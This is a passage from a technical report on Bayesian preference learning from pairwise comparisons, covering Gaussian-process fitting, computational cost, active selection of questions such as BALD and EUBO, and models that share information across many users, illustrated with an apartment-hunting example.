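Here S is the minimum of the convex expression and Λ is the curvature that the answers contribute. The first factor measures the height of the peak, and the second measures its width relative to the prior. For the apartment hunter's first answer, the formula gives 0.672 × 0.730 = 0.490, close to the exact 0.5. The gradient of this approximation has a formula too, so a program can adjust many kernel parameters at once without trying every combination. The 2026 tutorial uses Laplace's approximation for this step, although it samples from the exact posterior afterwards.

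Benavoli and colleagues instead split the comparisons at random into b groups, add up the probabilities of the groups and subtract b − 1. They then choose the parameters that maximise the result, which is a lower bound on the true marginal likelihood. Under a zero-mean prior, any single answer has probability one half, so no group can have a higher probability. With two or more groups, the bound is therefore never above zero, which makes it uninformative as a bound on a probability. In effect, the method maximises the sum of the group probabilities. This sum is a reasonable score for comparing kernels, but maximising it doesn't show how close the score is to the marginal likelihood.

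A more basic problem arises when there are few answers. In the last section, two answers, A over B and C over B, mildly supported a kernel under which A and C are alike. With s = 1, the marginal likelihood of these answers rises with k(A, C), from 0.304 for unrelated apartments to 0.366 when k(A, C) = 1. It rises further as s falls, reaching its maximum of 0.5 when k(A, C) = 1 and s = 0. A program that maximises the marginal likelihood would therefore use just two answers to set A and C as equally good and her rate of mistakes to zero. It would then give a probability of 100% to her choosing A over B again. Picking the single best setting ignores how weak the evidence for it is. Here the evidence is very weak, because her answers are only 1.6 times as probable under the best setting as they are with unrelated apartments and s = 1.

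Benavoli and colleagues warn that parameters fitted in this way can leave the uncertainty badly calibrated, especially early on. In a search that had to avoid unsafe options, they therefore fixed the kernel in advance. This works only if someone has a sensible idea of how quickly utility changes. A more fully Bayesian approach averages predictions over all plausible parameter settings, weighted by how well each fits the answers. Chu and Ghahramani mention this option but thought it might take too much computation in practice. Simpson and Gurevych do this only in part. They put a prior on the overall scale of the utilities, which determines how much noise matters, and infer it along with the utilities.

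### The cost of more options and more answers

Most of the computing time for Laplace's approximation goes to calculations with an n × n matrix, where n is the number of distinct options in the comparisons. This time grows with n³, so ten times as many apartments take about a thousand times as long. More comparisons between the same apartments add very little time. When Chu and Ghahramani raised the number of training comparisons from 100 to 1,000 in a timing test on the 201 documents described earlier, the time for one round of their calculation barely changed. The time for the support vector method grew roughly with the number of comparisons to the power 2.2, or about 160-fold over that range.

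Sampling from the exact posterior loses this advantage. The sampler has to factorise the covariance matrix of the m totals, which has a row for each comparison, like the matrix of the preference kernel. The work grows with the cube of the number of rows, so for all 1,225 pairs of 50 apartments, this step takes nearly 15,000 times as much work as it would with one row per apartment.

The computation is still manageable at moderate sizes. On a laptop, Benavoli and colleagues timed several methods on classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 examples. Laplace's approximation was always the fastest, but above about 2,200 examples their sampler produced its 3,100 draws faster than EP fitted its Gaussian. The test held the kernel parameters fixed, so these times don't include fitting them. In the much smaller searches of the 2021 paper, which did include fitting, the exact method had a lower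 median running time than Laplace's.

### Methods for large data sets

A shop with 10,000 products would need a matrix with 100 million entries, and computing with it would take about 10¹² operations. The usual remedy is to choose M inducing points, also called pseudo-inputs, which are real or invented reference options whose utilities summarise the whole function. The program infers these M utilities and estimates all the others from their covariance with them. This reduces the time from order n³ to order nM². With 500 inducing points, the shop would need about 2.5 billion operations, 400 times fewer. But if utility changes sharply in a region with no inducing point nearby, the approximation will smooth the change away.

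The program still has to go through all the data for every update, which Simpson and Gurevych say becomes a problem with thousands of data points. They use stochastic variational inference instead. Variational inference searches a manageable family of distributions for the one closest to the true posterior, by raising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The part of this bound that depends on the answers is a sum with one term per comparison, so a random batch of comparisons is enough to estimate which way to adjust the approximation. Each step uses a new batch, so over many steps the program learns from all the answers.

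With P comparisons in a batch and M inducing points, one step takes time of order PM² + P²M + M³, regardless of the number of products or the total number of comparisons. With P = 200 and M = 500, this is about 200 million operations per step. A larger data set may need more steps, but each step uses the same amount of memory.

Simpson and Gurevych replace each probit term with a Gaussian one and approximate Φ by a straight line around the current estimate, recomputing the line as the estimate improves. The resulting posterior is again Gaussian, so the errors from ignoring skew remain, and the inducing points can add others.

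Simpson and Gurevych applied the method to a model of many people at once. On a recommendation task, it was competitive with earlier methods that used less drastic approximations. It also handled thousands of people and items in a task about which arguments readers find convincing, and improved on the best previous results there. Both the model and the inference method were new, so we can't tell from that improvement how much accuracy the approximation loses. Benavoli and colleagues planned to use inducing points with skew Gaussian processes too, which would reduce the computation needed for the matrix operations without forcing the posterior to be symmetric.

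## Which comparison should the system ask for next?

Fifty apartments make 1,225 pairs, and the apartment hunter will lose patience long before she has compared them all. The posterior can help pick the questions worth asking her, but which ones those are depends on what the answers are for. A researcher who studies her values may want her whole utility function, including how she ranks apartments she would never rent, but a letting agent only needs to find one apartment she likes.

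### Learning the whole utility function

For the researcher, a good question is one whose answer removes a lot of uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the probability that she chooses a over b is p, the entropy of her answer is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.14 bits when p is 98% and zero when the answer is certain.

Houlsby and colleagues look for the question that most reduces the entropy of the posterior over g, the function that gives the utility difference for every pair. If D stands for the answers so far and y for the next one, the expected reduction is

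H[g | D] − E_y H[g | y, D].

This is hard to compute directly. The entropy of a distribution over functions can be poorly defined, and the program would have to recompute the posterior for both possible answers to every candidate question, or 2,450 times for 50 apartments. But the expression is the mutual information between g and y, which is symmetric: the answer provides as much information about g as g would provide about the answer. So it also equals

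H[y | D] − E_g H[y | g].

Both entropies now concern a single yes-or-no answer, and we can score every pair using only the current posterior. The first term is high when the model can't predict her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew g exactly, which comes from her own inconsistency. The difference is largest for pairs where each plausible utility function makes one answer very likely, but the functions disagree about which answer. Houlsby and colleagues therefore call the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

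If the posterior is approximately Gaussian, the score has a simple formula. Let m and V be the posterior mean and variance of the utility difference, with s = 1. Then

BALD ≈ h(Φ(m/√(1 + V))) − √(c/(c + V)) × exp(−m²/(2(c + V))),

where c = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09.

Two pairs can both have m = 0, so that the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and still get very different scores. If V is 0.01, the utility difference almost certainly lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the probability that she chooses a is between 42% and 58% under every plausible utility function. The model is already confident that the choice is a close call, so the question scores only 0.005 bits. If V is 4, differences of 2 and −2 are equally plausible. The first would make her choose a 98% of the time and the second would make her choose b 98% of the time, so this question scores 0.54 bits.

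Entropy sampling, an older method, uses only the first term. It gives both pairs the maximum score of 1 bit, so the system may keep asking her about apartments she finds equally good. BALD also produces a sensible first question. With the covariances from the start of this report, V is 0.4 for the two central apartments, A and C, and 1.6 for A and B. BALD's scores for these pairs are 0.15 and 0.36 bits, so the system should start with a pair of apartments that differ.

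Houlsby and colleagues tested the rule on five data sets with up to 1,000 users each. Each simulated session started with three or five comparisons per user. The program then picked ten more from a pool of 15 to 35 that the user had already answered, and predicted a few held-out comparisons. They repeated this 25 times with three models. One fitted each user separately, and the other two shared information between users, with or without features such as age. The table gives the average percentage of wrong predictions for two of these models:

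| Data set | Separate: random | Separate: entropy | Separate: BALD | Shared: random | Shared: entropy | Shared: BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 26.8 | 25.9 | 24.9 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Sushi | 21.2 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 14.4 |
| Films | 24.8 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| UK election | 33.8 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Heavy metals in soil | 19.7 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

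BALD beat random questions in all 15 combinations of data set and model. It was significantly better than entropy sampling in nine of them and significantly worse in two. Entropy sampling's largest advantage was on the election data with user features, where its error was 15.8% and BALD's was 20.2%.

In the shared model, entropy sampling alone achieved about 90% of BALD's average improvement over random questions. The two rules differ most on pairs whose utilities the model has already estimated to be close with high confidence, and there may have been few of these with so few answers per user. BALD's second term should therefore matter more in longer sessions. The datasets also vary in how directly they test human preferences, since one records metal concentrations in Swiss soil and another records votes for British parties.

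### Finding one good apartment

Suppose that after some answers the letting agent's model has the following estimates, with no correlation between apartments and s = 1:

| Apartment | Expected utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | −3 | 2 |
| E | −3 | 2 |

B and E are both poor, but the model gives little indication of which is worse. The variance of their difference is 4, so comparing them has a BALD score of 0.54 bits, the highest of any pair. But the question is useless to the agent. If she chooses B, its expected utility rises to −2.29, still far below those of A and C, so the agent recommends the same apartment as before.

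To measure what a question is worth to the agent, we can calculate how much it would raise the highest expected utility on the list, averaged over her possible answers. This quantity is called the knowledge gradient. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* shows that it has an exact formula when the current posterior is Gaussian. If she chooses a over b, the expected utility of any apartment x becomes

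μ(x) + (φ(t)/Φ(t)) × Cov(f(x), f(a) − f(b))/√(V + 1),

where t = (μ(a) − μ(b))/√(V + 1). The formula for the opposite answer follows by swapping a and b. Three possible questions then compare as follows:

| Question | BALD | Expected gain for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| B against E | 0.54 bits | 0 |
| A against D | 0.37 bits | 0.21 |
| A against C | 0.17 bits | 0.16 |

The agent should ask the person to compare A with D. D has a fair chance of being much better than A, though it probably isn't the best apartment, and an answer in its favour would change the recommendation. Comparing A with C can only rank two apartments that are likely to be about equally good.

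The case assumes that B and E are unrelated to the other apartments. If B and E differed only in whether they had a balcony, and balconies mattered for A and C too, the kernel would make her answer also change the utility estimates for the good apartments, and the question might be worth asking.

### Value of information in the sushi test

The preference elicitation system of Bonilla and colleagues chose its questions with a related rule, built on expected improvement. Let f_best be the estimated utility of the best option so far. The expected improvement of x is the average amount by which f(x) exceeds f_best, counting zero when it falls short:

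EI(x) = τ(zΦ(z) + φ(z)), with z = (μ(x) − f_best)/τ,

where τ is the standard deviation of f(x). With f_best = 1, it is 0.28 for apartment D, 0.20 for C and 0.001 for B. D comes out ahead of C despite its lower expected utility, because its utility is so uncertain.

Expected improvement scores single options, so Bonilla and colleagues added a step to score questions. For each pair, their program updates the posterior for each of the two possible answers and finds the highest expected improvement of any item under each. It averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the highest expected improvement before the question. They call this difference the expected value of information, and the program asks the question with the largest value. It measures the benefit to the user less directly than the knowledge gradient does, because it is based on the rise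 in expected improvement rather than the rise in the expected utility of the recommendation.

They tested the system on the 5,000 sushi rankings described earlier. It learned the kernel and noise parameters from 50 previous users, with about five comparisons for each of the ten types of sushi. It then asked each new user up to 16 questions and recommended a sushi after every answer. The loss was the gap in utility between the user's favourite and the recommendation, as a fraction of the favourite's utility.

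Bonilla and colleagues compared their system with two baselines, called restricted value of information and best and largest. Restricted value of information also estimated the value of each question, but it modelled the utilities of different items as independent and learned nothing from other users. Best and largest compared the current favourite with the item whose utility was most uncertain. Bonilla and colleagues' system had clearly lower loss than both, even after a few questions. Surprisingly, best and largest beat restricted value of information, which its designers had previously tested only on artificial data.

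It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better questions. The full system also learned from earlier users through a shared prior, which neither baseline had, so it would probably have given better recommendations even with the same questions. And if a user answers consistently, nine questions are enough to find the best of ten items without any model, by comparing two items, keeping the winner and comparing it with each remaining item in turn. The system is therefore best judged by its results over the first eight questions.

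### Searching an infinite set of options

Bonilla and colleagues could score all 45 pairs of sushi, but a designer who adjusts five sliders has infinitely many possible settings, and each one may take time to produce. Bayesian optimisation methods look for the maximum of a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. They fit a model such as a Gaussian process to the measurements so far, then use an acquisition function, a score like expected improvement, to decide where to measure next. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does the same with comparisons in place of measurements.

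*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) presents an early version, designed to help artists choose the look of a surface in computer graphics. It argues that learning the whole utility function wastes questions on regions the artist doesn't care about. Its program shows the artist two images, the one with the highest predicted utility and the one with the highest expected improvement. The paper's formula for expected improvement has a sign reversed, so if used as printed it would give apartment B a score of 4.0 instead of 0.001.

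In their user study, five people looked for a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. Each method had 50 trials:

| How the program chose the second image | Average clicks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected improvement | 8.56 | 5.23 |
| Highest variance | 17.87 | 8.60 |
| Random, spread evenly over the space | 18.40 | 7.87 |

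Choosing the most uncertain image, a common way to learn a whole function, was hardly better than choosing at random. Brochu and colleagues suspected this rule picks too many images from the corners of the space. The study is unusual in this field because real people answered the questions, but they judged similarity to an image on the screen, which is probably easier and more consistent than judging what they like. In simulations with six sliders, neither rule came close to the optimum within 50 questions.

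In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) thought expected improvement was too greedy because it can keep returning to options that already look good. They model the probability that one option beats another in a comparison, or duel. Their best rule first draws a random preference function from the posterior and picks the option with the highest average chance of beating the others under that draw. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which explores widely while the posterior is wide and explores less as it narrows. The rule then picks the opponent for which the winning probability itself is most uncertain. Like BALD, this avoids repeating close comparisons whose winning probability is already well estimated.

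González and colleagues compared the methods on four artificial functions of one or two variables, with 200 duels per run and 20 runs for most methods. The Thompson rule did best on all four, and Brochu's method did poorly. A rule that treated every option as unrelated to the others needed far more duels. On one function of two variables, it took about 4,000 to come close to its final answer, and they report similar results for the other functions. But their way of modelling duels doubles the number of input variables, and averaging over all possible opponents soon takes too much computation as the number of variables grows.

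### The expected utility of the best option

A simpler rule came from Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*. They score a pair by the expected utility of the better option in it:

EUBO(a, b) = E[max(f(a), f(b))].

For a Gaussian posterior, this equals μ(a)Φ(z) + μ(b)Φ(−z) + √V φ(z), with z = (μ(a) − μ(b))/√V. In the letting agent's example, the formula gives 1.32 for A against D, 1.28 for A against C and −2.20 for B against E, which ranks the three comparisons in the same order as the exact calculation.

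Lin and colleagues proved that if she never makes mistakes and only one question remains, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the best question to ask. The agent can always recommend the apartment she chose, so every question is worth at least its EUBO. Any question leads to one of two recommendations, r₁ or r₂, depending on her answer. If the agent instead asked her to compare r₁ and r₂, she would pick the better one and do at least as well. So no question can be worth more than the highest EUBO.

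This argument fails if she sometimes chooses the worse apartment by mistake. Lin and colleagues proved that the question EUBO chooses is then worth at most about 0.30s less than the best question would be with perfect answers. In our example, the best question would be worth 0.32 with perfect answers, so the proof guarantees a gain of only about 0.01. The actual gain is 0.21, so the rule can do much better than its guarantee.

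*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* describes EUBO as a lower bound on the exact value of a noisy question. The bound holds for answers without error, but it fails in our example, where EUBO gives 1.32 for A against D and the expected utility of the recommendation after her answer is only 1.21. The paper's exact rule, which accounts for mistaken answers, often outperformed earlier rules in its tests but did badly in some situations.

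Lin and colleagues designed EUBO for experiments with several outcomes, such as the safety and weight of a car design. They tested it with simulated decision-makers who chose the worse option 10% of the time. EUBO did at least as well as BALD and random questions on all the main test problems. Limiting questions to combinations of outcomes that seemed possible, given the experiments so far, mattered about as much as the choice of rule. BALD was close behind EUBO when both had this limit, and too many of EUBO's questions were about impossible combinations when it was removed.

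### Why ordinary expected improvement can stall

*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to questions with more than two options and compares it with expected improvement in more detail. Suppose the model's estimate of the current favourite's utility has almost no uncertainty. Measuring it again can't reveal an improvement, so a version of expected improvement taken from ordinary Bayesian optimisation leaves the favourite out of further questions. But comparing a new option with the favourite is one of the main ways to find out whether the new one is better. Comparing new options only with each other shows their relative order, not whether any of them beats the favourite.

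Astudillo and colleagues proved that a system using expected improvement can therefore keep falling short of the best option by a fixed amount, however many questions it asks. With EUBO, the expected shortfall after n questions goes to zero faster than 1/n, under conditions that include a finite set of options. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons need their own acquisition functions because comparing an option doesn't measure its utility, so uncertainty about that utility remains high.

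They also ran simulations on six problems with four to seven variables, including one based on people's preferences over 100 kinds of sushi. After an initial set of random questions, each method selected 150 more. With two options per question, EUBO did best on every problem except a car design task. It took about 7 to 12 seconds to choose a question, but the program can do this while the user is still thinking about the previous one. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) calls EUBO widely used.

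Showing people four options at once led to a good one in fewer questions, but each question takes more effort to answer. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of asking in an online study with 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour-enhanced images. The researchers recommend letting people rank several options and indicate how far apart those options are. They also warn that longer lists add to the workload and can make people less certain, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure of the burden.

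### Trees and driving styles

The rules for choosing the next comparison don't depend on a Gaussian process. *DT-PBO* (2025) uses a shallow decision tree, which divides the options by features such as oiliness and gives each group a Gaussian estimate of its utility. It then uses EUBO to choose which pairs to compare. A person can read the tree and check whether it describes her taste, which is difficult with a kernel.

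The tests used eight artificial functions, with 20 initial comparisons, 200 further ones and 20 runs per method. The tree did slightly worse than Gaussian processes on two smooth functions and better on three with many peaks and valleys, and it ran 10 to 400 times faster. It had trouble with smooth functions of more than seven variables. On the sushi rankings, both the tree and a Gaussian process found a person's favourite in fewer than nine questions about 70% of the time, which saves some questions compared with testing each sushi in turn against the current winner.

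Bad questions can cause discomfort as well as waste time. A passenger who helps to tune a self-driving car, for example, has to sit through every driving style she compares. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) used EUBO to tune five weights that penalise discomforts such as sideways acceleration and hard braking. They had found that tuning more than three such weights from scratch took an impractical number of drives.

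Their solution starts with 243 artificial comparisons derived from recordings of human drivers on a test track. The model assumes much more noise in these than in the passenger's own answers, so her answers can overrule them. In one simulated run, the standard method needed about 60 questions to do as well as the informed method did after one. The informed method also did better on average over five trials of each method, and mostly avoided extreme speeds and uncomfortable combinations of braking and turning.

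The experiment used a simulated passenger instead of real ones. It judged each drive by its similarity to one recorded driving style, and the artificial comparisons used the same measure with four other styles. The prior was therefore probably more helpful than it would be for a passenger who wants a style unlike any of these five.

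## How can one person's answers help predict another's?

In the driving experiment, using recordings of other drivers meant the simulated passenger had to answer dozens fewer questions. A letting agent with files on earlier clients might likewise need to ask a new client fewer questions. How much the files help depends on why the earlier clients disagreed with each other.

### Noise or different tastes?

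Suppose 1,000 clients have each compared apartments A and B once, and 70% chose A. They may all have the same mild preference for A. With s = 1, a utility difference of 0.524 makes each client choose A with probability Φ(0.524), or 70%. Alternatively, 70% of the clients may always prefer A and the other 30% always prefer B. One answer per client isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because both predict the same data.

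How well the agent can predict answers depends on which explanation is right. If everyone shares the mild preference, the agent can do no better than predict A for every client, which will be wrong 30% of the time. If tastes are split, the agent could in principle predict every answer by learning which clients want B.

Two independent answers from each client would settle the matter. The share choosing A both times is 0.7², or 49%, under the shared preference and 70% under the split. Most real populations probably lie somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, the utility difference varies between clients as a Gaussian with mean 1.05 and variance 3, which again makes 70% of them choose A on a single question:

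| Population | A twice | One of each | B twice | Chance of A from a client who has just chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares a mild preference | 49% | 42% | 9% | 70% |
| Preferences vary in direction and strength | 60% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 70% always want A, 30% always want B | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

A few repeats can tell the extremes apart. If ten clients each answer the same question twice and none of them switches, a shared mild preference is hard to believe, since it would produce that result only 0.4% of the time.

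Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general result without assuming a probit or any other formula for choices. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average answer. Single anonymous answers leave τ undetermined unless everyone gives the same answer. Repeats determine τ, because the chance that two different people disagree, minus the chance that one person disagrees with herself, equals τ/2. Two different people disagree 42% of the time in all three populations above, but τ is 0, 0.44 and 0.84 from top to bottom. Repeats can't show how many clients have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice; measuring that requires a "no preference" button.

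The second answer must also be independent of the first, and a client who remembers what she said last time will probably say it again. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked annotators to rate how similar two language model responses were, waited a long time before repeating a question and reversed the order of the pair. Annotators were highly consistent with themselves, but agreement between them on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise traced much of the disagreement in a case study of human labelling to stable personal tendencies. A lasting difference needn't be a difference in taste, though, because a client who misread the rent will also give the same answer twice.

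Response times can also help, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) model each decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. They prove that, under this model, choices and response times together determine the average utility difference in a population, even if each anonymous person gives only one answer. The main version of the model gives everyone the same threshold. That worries me more for the agent's office than for a laboratory, because a cautious client who decides slowly could easily be mistaken for an indifferent one.

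The agent rarely needs to repeat a question exactly. If clients who choose A over B also tend to choose C over B, and the others don't, the two groups differ in some lasting way. If all clients shared one utility function, a client's first answer wouldn't help predict her second. The models in the rest of this section rely on such patterns, so they need at least two answers from a good number of people. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak point out in *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons* that with only one answer per person, a method can't learn any individual's preferences and can at best learn how preferences are distributed in the population.

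### Between one model for all and one model each

The two simplest policies are to pool everyone's answers into one utility function or to fit each person separately. Simpson and Gurevych tried both on 100 people from the sushi data, along with a model that shares information between people while letting their tastes differ. These are the percentages of new comparisons that each predicted correctly:

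| Model | 5 answers per person | 20 answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function for everyone | 65% | 65% |
| A separate function for each person | 67% | 83% |
| Shared information, individual tastes | 71% | 84% |

More answers didn't help the pooled model, so its errors came mostly from differences in taste rather than noise. Separate models caught up quickly, and with 20 answers per person, sharing added little. Fitting a separate model to each person can therefore be sensible when each answers many questions. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) still fits people separately as they choose the settings of a wearable robot.

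### A common prior

For a new client with few answers, the most direct use of the old files is to build a better prior. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*, assume that each person's utilities are a separate draw from one Gaussian:

f_j ~ N(m, C) for every person j.

A single-user model sets m to zero and takes C from the kernel. Here the program learns both from earlier people, by alternating between two steps:

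1. Using the current m and C as the prior, compute each person's posterior mean μ_j and covariance S_j.
2. Set m to the average of the μ_j. Set C to the average of the S_j plus the average of (μ_j − m)(μ_j − m)ᵀ.

Birlutiu and colleagues also add a small term that keeps C stable when there are few people. They apply the steps to the weights in a sum of kernels rather than to the utilities. For a fixed list of options, the model is the same either way.

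The two parts of C correspond to the two explanations of disagreement. S_j measures the remaining uncertainty about person j's utilities, and the other part measures how far people's estimated utilities lie from the average. If all clients share one utility function and answer many questions, both parts shrink towards zero, and the estimate for a new client starts at everyone else's utilities with little uncertainty. C stays large if tastes differ, so a new client's estimate can move away from the average after a few answers.

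A learned C can also capture similarities that are missing from the listings. If clients who like A usually like another apartment too, because both have balconies that nobody wrote down, the two apartments' utilities will still have a high covariance. This works only for apartments that earlier clients have compared. For an apartment unlike any of those, the sum of kernels gives a utility close to zero with almost no uncertainty, which is far too confident.

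The tests used listening experiments with 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing. Each person made 576 comparisons between sounds processed with different hearing-aid settings. Birlutiu and colleagues left out one person at a time, learned the prior from the others in the same group, and compared its predictions with those of a flat prior that assumed nothing. They scored only the predictions on which the two models disagreed. After only a few answers, the learned prior was right significantly more often. The models disagreed less as the answers accumulated. Leaving out the predictions on which they agreed makes the difference look bigger than a comparison of overall accuracy would.

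A single Gaussian suits a population whose tastes spread around an average. It fits the 70/30 split badly because it puts most of its probability between the two groups, where nobody's tastes lie. Birlutiu and colleagues divided their listeners into two groups by hand and suggested that a program might find such groups itself. Later models do this.

### Similar people, similar tastes

The common prior treats every new client alike until she answers something. But the agent usually knows her age, her job and whether she has children. Bonilla and colleagues use such descriptions by multiplying a kernel over people by a kernel over items:

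Cov(f_u(a), f_v(c)) = k_people(u, v) × k_items(a, c).

One client's answer then informs predictions about another in proportion to both the similarity between the clients and the similarity between the apartments. Suppose again that k(A, C) = 0.8 and that B has no covariance with A or C. An earlier client, whose similarity to the new one is 0.5, chose A over B. The covariance between the two clients' utility differences for A and B is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the correlation in the arcsine formula is 1/3. The chance that the new client chooses A over B rises from 50% to 60.8%, compared with 73.2% if she had given that answer herself. The earlier client's answer also raises the chance that she chooses C over B from 50% to 59.7%.

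The system can make a personal recommendation to someone who hasn't answered a single question, but it relies on a strong assumption that people's descriptions determine how similar their utility functions are. Two clients with the same description have similarity 1, so the model gives them the same utility function and treats every disagreement between them as noise. If two clients have very different descriptions, the model transfers almost nothing from one to the other, however often their answers agree.

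### A few shared functions

Houlsby and colleagues let the answers themselves show who resembles whom. Their model builds each person's preferences from D functions that everyone shares:

g_u(a, b) = w_u1 h₁(a, b) + … + w_uD h_D(a, b).

Each h is a Gaussian process with the preference kernel, and each person u has their own weights w. Suppose h₁ favours central apartments and h₂ favours large ones, with h₁(A, B) = 2 and h₂(A, B) = −1. A client with weights 1 and 0.5 has a utility difference of 1.5 and chooses A 93% of the time. A client with weights 0.5 and 2 has a difference of −1 and chooses A 16% of the time.

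The program infers the functions and the weights together from everyone's answers, without being told that location and size matter. Once it has a good estimate of the functions, it only has to learn a new client's weights, which in this example means two numbers instead of the utilities of fifty apartments. Weights can be negative, so another client who reliably wants the opposite of what the new client wants is as informative as one who agrees with her.

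The data don't support reading the shared functions as the separate things people care about. The program could double h₁ and halve everyone's weight on it, or mix h₁ and h₂ into two new functions and adjust the weights to match, and every prediction would stay the same.

Because the weights have mean zero, the model predicts exactly 50% for every comparison when a new client has no answers or description, even if all 1,000 earlier clients preferred A to B. A common prior would have put her close to the average from the start. Houlsby and colleagues also offer a version in which the weights depend on a description of the person through another Gaussian process. This version can use that description to predict a newcomer's preferences.

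### Testing the three against each other

Houlsby and colleagues compared all these models on the five data sets from their tests of question selection, keeping 100 users in each. The models learned from 20 comparisons per user for sushi, films and the election, 15 for the soil data and 30 for the synthetic data. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions, averaged over 25 random splits:

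| Data set | Separate models | User features | Common prior | Shared functions | Shared functions and user features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 22.6 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| Sushi | 18.7 | 26.6 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| Films | 21.7 | 30.2 | 16.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| UK election | 30.0 | 40.1 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 19.9 |
| Heavy metals in soil | 18.1 | 25.4 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.9 |

The common prior and the shared functions both beat separate models on every dataset. They performed about equally well, except on the election data, where the common prior did better. I suspect a strong average ranking of the parties helped it there, since the shared functions have no average to start from.

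On the sushi data, the model with shared functions took 4.3 seconds to train, compared with 20 for the common prior and 215 for the model with user features. The 215 seconds exclude the time spent tuning that model's kernel. Separate models took 0.8 seconds. The difference between shared functions and the common prior matters more in larger populations, because the common prior needs a full Gaussian process for every user, while the shared-function model needs only D of them, one for each shared function. Houlsby and colleagues used 20 shared functions throughout. The synthetic data was generated from only five, but the extra functions did no visible harm.

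Surprisingly, the model in the column for user features did worse on all four real data sets than separate models, which share nothing between people. Adding user features to the shared functions also raised the error on all four. The features helped only on the synthetic data, which Houlsby and colleagues generated from their own model. Their explanation is that people with similar features didn't have similar preferences, so the features made the models use answers from the wrong people.

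I doubt that useless features fully explain this model's 26.6% error rate, compared with 18.7% for separate models. A well-tuned kernel over people could have treated everyone as dissimilar and come close to fitting separate models. The tuning may have gone wrong. Only this model had its kernel weights fitted to held-out data with automatic relevance determination, which can easily overfit when there are many features. The others used a simple rule based on the typical distance between items.

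Houlsby and colleagues had also written their own versions of both rivals. They gave them the preference kernel and expectation propagation, and argued that this probably improved them and was the fairest way to compare the underlying ideas. That seems reasonable, but it means the table doesn't measure the systems that Birlutiu's and Bonilla's groups built. (Their footnote even describes the hearing-aid method as based on sampling, though Birlutiu and colleagues chose approximations that avoid it.)

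### Do descriptions of people help?

In *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning*, Khan, Ko and Seeger (2014) ran Bonilla and colleagues' code on 200 people from the sushi data, with three training comparisons each. They scored each model by the average −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual answer. Lower scores are better, and a coin flip scores 1. The model scored 0.897 with user features and 0.910 without them, so the features improved the original system's score by only about 1%. Replacing Laplace's approximation with expectation propagation improved the score by 4%. All these scores are somewhat optimistic because Khan and colleagues picked the kernel settings that did best on the test data.

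Simpson and Gurevych found a similar pattern. With five answers per person, their model was one percentage point more accurate with user features than without. With 20 answers it was one point less accurate, and in a larger test with 100 types of sushi it was two points less accurate. These differences are close to the variation between repetitions. If the effect is real, it suggests that a description of a person makes predictions slightly more accurate when the system has no other information about her, but less accurate once it has her own answers.

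Knowing a person's region helps little in predicting their food preferences, even though regional differences in Japan are well documented. Suppose 75% of people in one region choose A and 65% in another. The best prediction is still A for everyone, so knowing the region doesn't improve accuracy.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether demographics help predict a person's answers. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added layers for sociodemographic groups to a neural network that predicts how individual annotators label toxic comments, and found no significant improvement. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), however, reports that adding either demographic information or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%. Seror (2025), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, studied American grocery purchases and found that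 standard demographics explained only a modest part of the differences in shoppers' preferences. I expect a new client's age and region to replace only a question or two about her preferences.

### Larger crowds

The models so far each do one thing well. The common prior has an average, the shared functions find people with overlapping tastes, and a separate Gaussian process can follow one person wherever her answers lead. Khan and colleagues put the three together:

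f_u(a) = μ_a + v_a · w_u + s_u(a).

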